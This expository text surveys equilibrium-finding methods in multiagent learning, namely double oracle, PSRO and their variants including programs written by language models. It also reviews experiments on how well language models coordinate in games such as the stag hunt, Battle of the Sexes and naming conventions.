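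In the climbing game from the last section, where the best outcome pays 11, a random start leads to the following rounds.

| Round | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Payoff to each agent | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both choose at random | −3.4 | Row 3 and column 3 |
| 2 | Row 3, column 3 | 5 | Row 2 |
| 3 | Row 2, column 3 | 6 | Column 2 |
| 4 | Row 2, column 2 | 7 | None |

Row 1 is a best reply only if the partner plays column 1 at least 5/16 of the time, and column 1 is a best reply only if the partner plays row 1 at least that often. The random partner in round 1 plays its first action often enough, but it plays its second action just as often, and an agent playing row 1 or column 1 would lose 30 each time. From round 2 on, neither agent's equilibrium strategy includes its first action, so row 1 and column 1 are never added.

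Adding best replies can also lead agents away from a good outcome. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) gives the example of the traveller's dilemma. Two agents each claim an amount from 1 to 5, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. If both claim 5, each gets 6. But claiming 4 against 5 gives 7, claiming 3 against 4 gives 6, and so on. Double oracle adds one lower claim per round, and each agent's equilibrium payoff falls from 6 to 5, 4, 3 and finally 2. Both claiming 1 is the full game's only equilibrium, so the algorithm has worked correctly, although each agent got three times as much in the first restricted game.

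### Replies from a learning algorithm

In a game such as poker, a strategy is a whole policy, and finding an exact best reply may be impractical. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact search with reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a random policy for each agent. In each round, it simulates games between the collected policies to estimate their payoffs, then chooses a target distribution over those policies. It trains a new policy for each agent against the other agents' policies, drawn from the target distribution, and adds the new policies to the collection.

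Several older methods are special cases of PSRO with different targets. PSRO becomes double oracle if the target is an equilibrium of the restricted game, and fictitious play if the target gives all earlier policies equal weight. If the target is only the latest policy, the agents reply to each other's last reply.

Suppose each stag hunter's initial collection contains one copy each of Stag and Hare. If the target is the equilibrium (Stag, Stag), the best reply is Stag. If the target instead gives every copy equal weight, the best reply is Hare, and adding a copy of Hare each round reduces Stag's weight from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4. But if the collection starts with four copies of Stag and one of Hare, the best reply under equal weighting is Stag, and its weight grows. Wang and Wellman note that the starting strategies and the tie-breaking rule almost completely determine which equilibrium double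 oracle finds.

Lanctot and colleagues worried that replies to an exact equilibrium would work well only against that equilibrium, so their targets give every collected policy at least a small probability. This makes the replies more robust but doesn't add missing strategies. If the collection contains only Hare and random play, the partner hunts stag at most half the time, so the best reply is always Hare.

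Their experiments measured how far agents depend on the partner they trained with. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with light beams, they paired policies from separate training runs. Agents that had learned independently lost 34 per cent of their reward on the smallest map and 72 per cent on the largest. With a parallel version of PSRO, the losses were 5.5 and 15 per cent. But PSRO did not always bring higher rewards. In a task where both agents scored when both reached their destinations, pairs from the same run averaged 90 with parallel PSRO and 109 with independent learning.

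### What approximate replies guarantee

If learned replies always earn within 0.1 of the true best reply, the algorithm can still stop when no agent's learned reply earns more than the agent already gets. No agent can then gain more than 0.1 by switching strategies, so the profile is an approximate equilibrium. In large games there is usually no proof that learning comes this close. If learning misses a profitable reply, the algorithm can stop at a profile that is not even an approximate equilibrium.

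Wang and Wellman checked some of their results by training networks to look for profitable deviations, and found gains of only about 0.01. This is good evidence but not proof, since the networks may also have missed more profitable deviations.

In the stag hunt, a training error could even help. If agent 1's training wrongly returns Stag, Stag stays in its collection because the algorithm never discards a strategy. Agent 2's best reply is still Hare, but if its training makes the same mistake in that round or any later one, (Stag, Stag) becomes part of the restricted game. A solver that picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff then selects that outcome.

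### Games that are not zero-sum

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) introduces Joint PSRO, which lets agents coordinate through a shared random signal. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. In Bach or Stravinsky, a coin flip can decide which concert both agents attend, which gives each 8.5 on average, compared with about 4.1 in the mixed equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker concept in which each agent must decide whether to obey before it hears its part.

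Joint PSRO converges to these kinds of equilibria with any number of players. Marris and colleagues tested it with exact best replies on a small poker game, a purely cooperative game and a negotiation game called Sheriff. It converged quickly in three-player poker. The targets normally used in PSRO failed in the cooperative game.

A mediator can only recommend strategies in the collection, so in a stag hunt, a collection that starts with only Hare still ends with only Hare. Wang and Wellman found a similar limit in a bargaining game where two players take turns proposing how to divide several items. They had each new policy maximise a combination of both players' payoffs instead of only the agent's own.

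| What each new policy maximises | Total payoff at the equilibrium found |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | 9.21 |
| Own payoff, minus a penalty for inequality | 11.39 |
| Weighted sum of both payoffs | 12.68 |
| Own payoff, plus the product of both payoffs | 13.93 |

Wang and Wellman also tried five targets, including the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, while each new policy maximised only its own payoff. On average, even the best profile in the resulting restricted games had a total payoff below 12.68. The strategies needed for better deals were missing, so choosing better among the collected strategies could not have closed the gap.

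These objectives take the partner's payoff into account, but they still give an agent in the stag hunt no reason to try Stag alone. If its partner hunts hare, switching to Stag lowers the agent's own payoff from 3 to 0 and leaves the partner's at 3. The weighted sum therefore falls if the agent's own payoff has any weight, and the product falls to zero.

Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, instead train each reply to stay close to a policy that imitates behaviour with high total payoffs. Their method tended to find better equilibria than ordinary PSRO in a bargaining game and a social dilemma, without extra simulation. It might help in the stag hunt if play starts at random, since two stag hunters would then earn 4 each in a quarter of the simulated games. If the collection contained only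 Hare, the method would have no such behaviour to imitate.

Other variants reward new policies for differing from the old ones. A bonus of more than 3 would make agents prefer Stag as a reply to Hare, and once both had added Stag, the target would determine which equilibrium they reached. But these methods are mainly for zero-sum games in which strategies beat one another in cycles, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A-PSRO* that diversity alone does not guarantee progress towards an equilibrium.

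*A-PSRO* scores a strategy by what it earns when the partner plays the best reply to it. Stag scores 4 and Hare 3, so this measure favours Stag even if the partner currently hunts hare. In the climbing game, row 1 scores 11, row 2 scores 7 and row 3 scores 5. In experiments that included an enlarged stag hunt, the method reached the best equilibrium, while other versions of PSRO often stayed at worse ones.

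The score assumes that the partner will adapt, but this assumption can fail. In Bach or Stravinsky, each agent's favourite concert scores 10 and the other scores 7. If both agents chose the strategy with the highest score, they would go to different concerts and get nothing. Calculating the scores also requires finding the partner's best reply to each candidate strategy, which is easy in a payoff table but not with neural networks. A fast method for all games is unlikely to exist, since *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021) notes that finding correlated equilibria with high total payoffs is NP-hard in general.

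### Programs written by language models

Recent versions of PSRO use a language model to write each new strategy as a computer program. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and either the code or a description of the policies in the target, then asks it for a program that would beat them. The paper tests the method on two zero-sum games, repeated rock-paper-scissors and repeated Leduc poker.

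In rock-paper-scissors, each final strategy's score was its average result against 43 hand-written programs, minus its loss to the most damaging one. The best version of the new method scored 122, while PSRO with a neural network scored −532. A language model that predicted its opponent's moves without writing a program scored 126.

Hennes and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to other kinds of game, but some of its rules depend on having an opponent to beat. One version revises the new program only while it is losing to the target. Breaking even is good enough in a symmetric zero-sum game, but a hare hunter's payoff of 3 is already positive, so the same rule would never lead to a revision. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) adds a program to its collection once it wins more than 60 per cent of its games. This test makes no sense when both agents earn the same payoff.

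Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested coordination directly in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Two agents took turns using OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite their programs, and the model was given the partner's code each time. The method didn't build up a collection of programs, so it was a form of best-reply dynamics. The agents quickly reached the best outcome in three small games, including the penalty game and a version of the climbing game in which each agent earned 11.

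Reading the partner's code explains part of this success. In the penalty game, an agent that can see which of the two best outcomes its partner has chosen matches it. But this doesn't explain how the first agent chose its part of the outcome worth 11 in the climbing game, since exact best replies from random play lead to a different outcome. The model may have picked out the highest number in the small payoff table, or recognised a game that has been in the literature since 1998.

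Results were less stable in a foraging task on a grid, where both agents had to load each item of food together. Some runs came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later stages. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the pair of programs from the 16th step, which had the highest total reward, instead of the last pair.

A language model can also write one program for all the agents, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which both study social dilemmas that unfold over many steps. The program receives each agent's number, so it can give agents different tasks. The model revises the program after seeing how the whole group performed. A single revision could move every hunter from Hare to Stag, which no sequence of individual best replies can do. But a high group score doesn't show that the agents are at an equilibrium,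 because one agent might still gain by running a different program.

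## Language models playing coordination games

A language model can also play a game directly. Experimenters describe the rules and payoffs in words, and the model answers with an action. That action may not be a best reply, so a failure to coordinate has three possible explanations. The model may not best-reply to its forecast of what its partner will do, it may best-reply to a wrong forecast, or it may best-reply to a correct forecast and so stay at an equilibrium that is bad for both agents.

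With Skyrms's payoffs, Stag is the best reply only if the partner hunts stag more than 75 per cent of the time. If a model chooses Hare, the choice alone doesn't show why the model chose it.

| Model's forecast that its partner hunts stag | How often the partner really does | Why the model chose Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | It did not best-reply to its forecast |
| 20 per cent | 90 per cent | It best-replied to a wrong forecast |
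| 20 per cent | 20 per cent | It best-replied correctly at a bad equilibrium |

An experiment therefore has to record the model's forecast, its choice and the partner's behaviour. Experimenters can also test the model by giving it a correct forecast, which should change its choice only in the second row.

### A partner that takes turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The models played 1,224 two-action games of ten rounds each, against one another and against copies of themselves. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 99 per cent of its highest possible score in games with one obviously best outcome for both agents, but 80 per cent in the family of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

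The Battle of the Sexes had the same payoffs as the choice between Bach and Stravinsky, 10 for matching on an agent's favourite and 7 for matching on the other option. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, so Akata and colleagues programmed a partner to alternate, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner in five and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating too.

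In a separate run, GPT-4 had to predict its partner's next move, and its predictions followed the pattern from round 5 onwards. When it had to predict before choosing, it began to alternate at round 5 and matched its partner in 80 per cent of rounds, which is worth 71 points. So of the 35 points GPT-4 originally lost, 14 came from rounds 2 and 4, before it could predict the pattern, and 21 came from rounds 6, 8 and 10, when it could have predicted its partner's move but didn't act accordingly.

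This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not best-reply to a forecast it could make. It is not conclusive, because GPT-4 may make no forecast unless the prompt requires one. Insisting on a favourite option can also be sensible if the partner might give in, but that can't explain GPT-4's choice in the last round, when it had nothing left to gain from insisting.

GPT-4 still matched its partner only half the time when the experimenters changed the letters naming the options, shuffled the options, or replaced points with dollars or coins. When they changed the payoffs to make the other option better for GPT-4, it always chose that option instead. In a further experiment with 195 people, players coordinated more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes if they faced the version of GPT-4 that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own.

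In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Letting models communicate doesn't reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication consistently improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in the Battle of the Sexes.

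### Checking choices against forecasts

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for their forecasts and also tried to read those forecasts from the models' internal activity. In one test, the model repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent with fixed action probabilities. They trained a simple linear predictor, called a probe, to recover the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity. Across this and two other types of game, probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four out of five comparisons.

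Best replies to the forecasts that the probes recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. This suggests that the models contained useful information that they did not use. However, the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so a probe may find information that does not affect the model's choice. A consistent preference for certain action letters explained some of the poor choices. Adding the recovered forecasts to the prompt did not consistently raise payoffs.

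In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7 per cent of the decisions checked, and in 96.3 per cent when the prompt supplied a correct forecast. Most of its errors therefore came from missing or wrong forecasts. The paper notes that a simple rule could turn the supplied forecast into an action, so the result doesn't show how the model makes decisions by itself.

A wrong forecast of an opponent's play matters only if it changes the best reply. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looks in a model's written reasoning for its view of its opponent. Against tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's previous move, the best reply was to cooperate. The model misidentified this opponent in almost half the rounds, and it cooperated when it identified the opponent correctly. The model correctly identified an opponent that moved at random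 only 26 per cent of the time, but it chose the best action, which was to defect, 87 per cent of the time because it tended to defect when uncertain.

The interpretation of a score also depends on the number of available actions. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tests models, including versions of Qwen and Mistral, in five games with hidden information, and compares each choice with the best replies to the model's stated forecast. A random choice would be a best reply 50 per cent of the time in Kuhn poker, a very small card game, but only 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice. The models' choices closed between 5 and 24 per cent of the gap between chance and full agreement. A model that closed 24 per cent of the gap in both games would choose a best reply 62 per cent of the time in Kuhn poker and 33 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice, even though its tendency to best-reply was equally strong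 in each.

The forecast must also be a probability. A model that assigns a 70 per cent probability to the other player choosing Stag should choose Hare in Skyrms's game, but an experimenter who records only the likelier action, Stag, would count Hare as a mistake. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) avoids this error by converting phrases about likelihood in the model's answer into weights and checking which action has the highest expected payoff.

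### Two to ten options

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of actions directly. They tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 smaller models with publicly available weights. Two copies of a model played a single round with two to ten actions. The prompt gave the payoffs, told each copy that its partner was the same model, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. The experimenters rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination.

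A score of 1 means the best joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 the worst outcome. Adding actions did not noticeably lower the scores. Averaged over the games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.89 with two actions and 0.97 with ten, while Mistral 7B scored 0.37 with two and 0.43 with ten. The comparison is imperfect because the Battle of the Sexes, in which several models did poorly, was included only up to five actions.

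The type of game mattered more. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 when the agents had to choose different actions. In a two-action game that pays 1 for differing and 0 for matching, a score of −0.5 means the agents differ only a quarter of the time. Each copy of the model may be best-replying to a wrong forecast. If both expect the other to choose A, both choose B, much as two stag hunters swap actions when they reply simultaneously.

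Two identical agents with identical information can choose differently at most half the time in such a game, as with the two taxis that shared a policy. That would give a score of 0, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 when the agents had to differ, so something must have distinguished the two copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts included those names, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would be enough for the copies to choose differently.

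A model can score well without best-replying. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it must have cooperated fairly often, although defecting is the best reply whatever a player expects the other to do. It may have reasoned that its copy would make the same choice, in which case cooperating looks better.

An extra action did much more harm in games between two teams of two or three agents. Sinishaw and colleagues ran these games only with the smaller models, because the two commercial ones would have cost too much. In coordination games, Gemma 4 e4B scored 0.13 with two actions and −0.12 with three. In games where each team had to get a target number of agents to choose an action, DeepSeek-R1 14B's score fell from 0.59 to 0.21. Three agents can split across two actions in 4 ways and across three actions in 10. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the extra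 combinations make teammates harder to predict, but they did not test this explanation by asking the models for forecasts.

### Agreeing on a name

Larger populations can settle on a convention without any agent knowing that the population exists. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed the letters in random order, along with the results of the agent's last five interactions.

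Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter within 15 population rounds, a unit of time scaled to population size. Llama 2 70B took longer. Llama 3 70B populations also reached agreement with 200 agents and lists of 26 letters.

The agents' early choices were close to best replies. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose only M or Q, after its first interaction it kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if the two letters had matched and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if they had not. With two letters, both responses mean choosing whatever the last partner chose.

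Agents began to prefer M once they had seen one partner choose each letter, which left neither letter clearly the better reply. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. As a result, all 40 populations settled on M, although individual agents had no significant preference at the start. Populations of Llama 3 70B agents also settled on M every time, and those of Llama 2 70B agents did so in 36 runs out of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations settled on M in 26, which is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

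The available labels can determine the outcome before the agents learn anything. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 70B agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start, and every population settled on it. The list of ten letters did not include A. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar effect in five other models. Their agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions, which the paper attributes to the name itself, not its position. Such agents coordinate because they share a preference, so their success is not evidence that they reply to one another.

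*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on tasks where one option may stand out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has two agents choose repeatedly among permuted levers with equal payoffs, which makes such differences less useful as cues.

### Agents that never change their name

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that could use only one name. They started each population with everyone using M or everyone using Q, and counted how many agents restricted to the other name it took to overturn the convention.

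| Model | Population | Restricted agents needed to overturn M | Restricted agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

Both letters have the same payoff, so if agents best-reply to what they have seen, the number of agents restricted to the new letter needed to make the others switch should be the same in both directions. In a large population, agents that follow the majority of the last five letters they saw would switch once about 17 per cent of the population was restricted in this way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close, at 21 per cent in both directions. Llama 3.1 70B agents clearly failed to best-reply, because they abandoned Q even though they had seen nothing else. The other models' thresholds are harder to compare because Llama 3 70B had a shorter memory and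 the experimenters limited the time for the change.

Thresholds varied just as widely in the later benchmark. Two models gave up a convention when 20 per cent of the population opposed it, and five did so only at 30 per cent or more. Two never gave it up, and another two never formed a convention.

### Safe choices that are best replies

No letter in these experiments has a higher payoff than another, so the populations can't get stuck on a worse convention. Players can get stuck on a worse equilibrium in the stag hunt, where Sinishaw and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, and Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B between 0.7 and 0.9, so these models mostly avoided it. But each copy had the information that its partner was the same model, which may have increased its confidence that they would match.

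Confidence in the partner matters even more in the shared task in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026). Two agents earn 0.55 each if both choose Query and 0.35 each if both choose Local. If they differ, the agent that chose Query loses 0.10 and the other earns 0.50. Query is the best reply only if the partner chooses it more than 90 per cent of the time, so an agent that is 85 per cent sure its partner will choose Query should choose Local. An experimenter who sees only that choice could easily mistake it for poor reasoning.

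Changing the payoffs can help to reveal a model's forecast of its partner's choice. The two stag hunts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) have suitable payoffs. In the first, stag is the best reply if the partner hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. In the second, the threshold is three quarters. A model that expects its partner to hunt stag 70 per cent of the time in both games should therefore hunt stag in the first and hare in the second.

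In minimum-effort games, language models need similar confidence in one another for higher effort to be worthwhile. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), five agents choose efforts from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the lowest effort minus twice its own. By the same calculation as for groups of people, raising effort by one level increases an agent's expected payoff only if each of the other four, choosing independently, is more than 90 per cent likely to choose at least the new level. Low effort may therefore be a best reply even for an agent that expects most of the others to try harder.

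*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) has ten agents each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the group's lowest effort minus their own. It lists effort 0 as the Nash equilibrium, but any effort is an equilibrium if all the agents choose it, as in the experiments with people. High effort can therefore be a best reply, and low effort doesn't show that the agents reason better. In some versions, the agents can discuss strategy before they choose. Discussion leaves the payoffs unchanged, so comparing the agents' forecasts and efforts with and without it would show whether pessimistic forecasts were keeping effort low.
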